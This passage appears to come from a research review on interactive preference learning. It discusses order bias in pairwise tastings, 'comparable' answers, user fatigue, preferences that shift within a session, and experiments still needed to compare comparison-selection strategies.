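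*In the real world, people prefer their last whisky when tasting options* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues) examined records of 136 tastings held outside the laboratory, each with seven whiskies. People rated the last whisky highest and chose it as their favourite more often. But *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that judges on a televised baking competition favoured the first dish in blind tastings. So a designer can't assume that one fixed correction for order will suit every task.

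In the loop, the user has always seen the current best before the challenger, so showing the two candidates in random positions does not remove the effect of time. If the user has to view them one after the other, the system could sometimes show the current best again after the challenger.

### Close calls and tired users

Close comparisons become common once the current best is good, and the usual remedy is to let people give a third answer instead of choosing one of the two candidates. People training the e-puck robot could call two runs comparable, and Wilde and colleagues' participants could answer "About Equal". Erarslan and colleagues use a "can't tell" answer for the same purpose.

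Akrour and colleagues count a "comparable" answer as one win and one loss when updating the posterior. If P is the probability that the challenger wins, the two together contribute P × (1 − P). Under their ridge model, this product is 0.25 when the two runs have equal utility and falls to zero when the margin reaches M, beyond which the user never errs. A "comparable" answer therefore favours weights that give the two runs nearly equal utility.

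Users could also call two runs comparable, an option added because some pairs were equally inappropriate. But if a user calls two useless runs comparable without looking closely, and their utilities actually differ by more than M, the answer permanently rules out the true weights.

A user who doesn't distinguish between good candidates can also slow the search. In a grid-world simulation in the same study, the simulated expert preferred whichever behaviour reached the target first, but ignored how long the robot then stayed there. After 60 answers, only 75% of the runs had learned to reach the target. Akrour and colleagues suspect that this rule made the system explore too much. They propose showing shorter, more focused behaviours, which people could judge more precisely.

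None of these experiments measured fatigue. Pădurean and colleagues limited the number of questions to keep the task manageable, and an average session lasted 7.5 minutes. UserAlign's win rates rose by 3 to 8 points between the halfway point and the end, so the later answers were still useful. But the increase doesn't show whether people were making more mistakes late in the session.

Candidates become more alike as the user gets tired, so it is hard to tell whether late mistakes come from fatigue or from comparing similar candidates. A study could separate these causes by asking some easy questions near the end and repeating a few early comparisons. More mistakes on the easy questions, and not only on close pairs, would suggest fatigue.

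### Preferences that change during the session

Hu and colleagues' model assumes that winning a comparison makes a candidate more attractive. If this is right, answering the questions changes the preferences the system is trying to learn. Feature weights cannot represent this change properly, because the winner gains value but other candidates with similar features do not.

This could also have affected the results for UserAlign, which shows the current best candidate in every comparison. By the end of a session, its final choice may have won several times, whereas with random pairs each candidate appeared only once on average, and the default output was new to everyone. Some of UserAlign's lead may therefore come from repeated wins rather than from finding a candidate that the user would have preferred at the start. Testing the learned weights on new prompts, as Shenfeld and colleagues did,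 avoids this problem.

People may also discover what they want as they see more candidates. Wilde and colleagues asked participants to write down their preferences before training, to encourage consistent answers. Pădurean and colleagues asked participants who were following their own tastes to think about those tastes first. These steps may make the answers more reliable, but they suit people who can already describe what they want.

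Akrour and colleagues' remedy is the noise setting that varies from one answer to the next, but their posterior still treats old and new answers alike. If a user changes their mind after ten answers, the estimate will mix the old and new tastes until enough new answers arrive. Giving recent answers more weight would help the estimate adapt faster, but it would also discard useful information from users whose tastes had stayed the same.

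### Experiments that are still missing

Nobody in these studies used a preference-learning system for long. Shenfeld and colleagues tested their weights on new prompts, but in the same session as the training questions. It remains unknown whether weights learned on one day still suit the user a month later, or how often the system would have to ask again.

Like the simulations, the studies with people do not compare the loop with a method that freely chooses both candidates. The e-puck system learned weights and kept the current best, but it was not compared with another method. Besedeš and colleagues compared procedures with and without a standing favourite, but their participants chose among fixed gambles, and no system learned from the answers. UserAlign keeps the model's favourite in each pair, while PReF and the system by Wilde and colleagues choose both options.

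A direct test would need three groups of people. The system would compare each challenger with the last winner in the first group, compare it with the candidate the model rates highest in the second, and choose both candidates freely in the third. The test would probably have to be larger than the UserAlign study, which had 120 people per group, because detecting a difference between win rates of 80% and 85% with 80% power takes about 900 per group. Having each person use two of the methods and then compare the final results could reduce the number of people needed, but it would double the number of questions each person answers.
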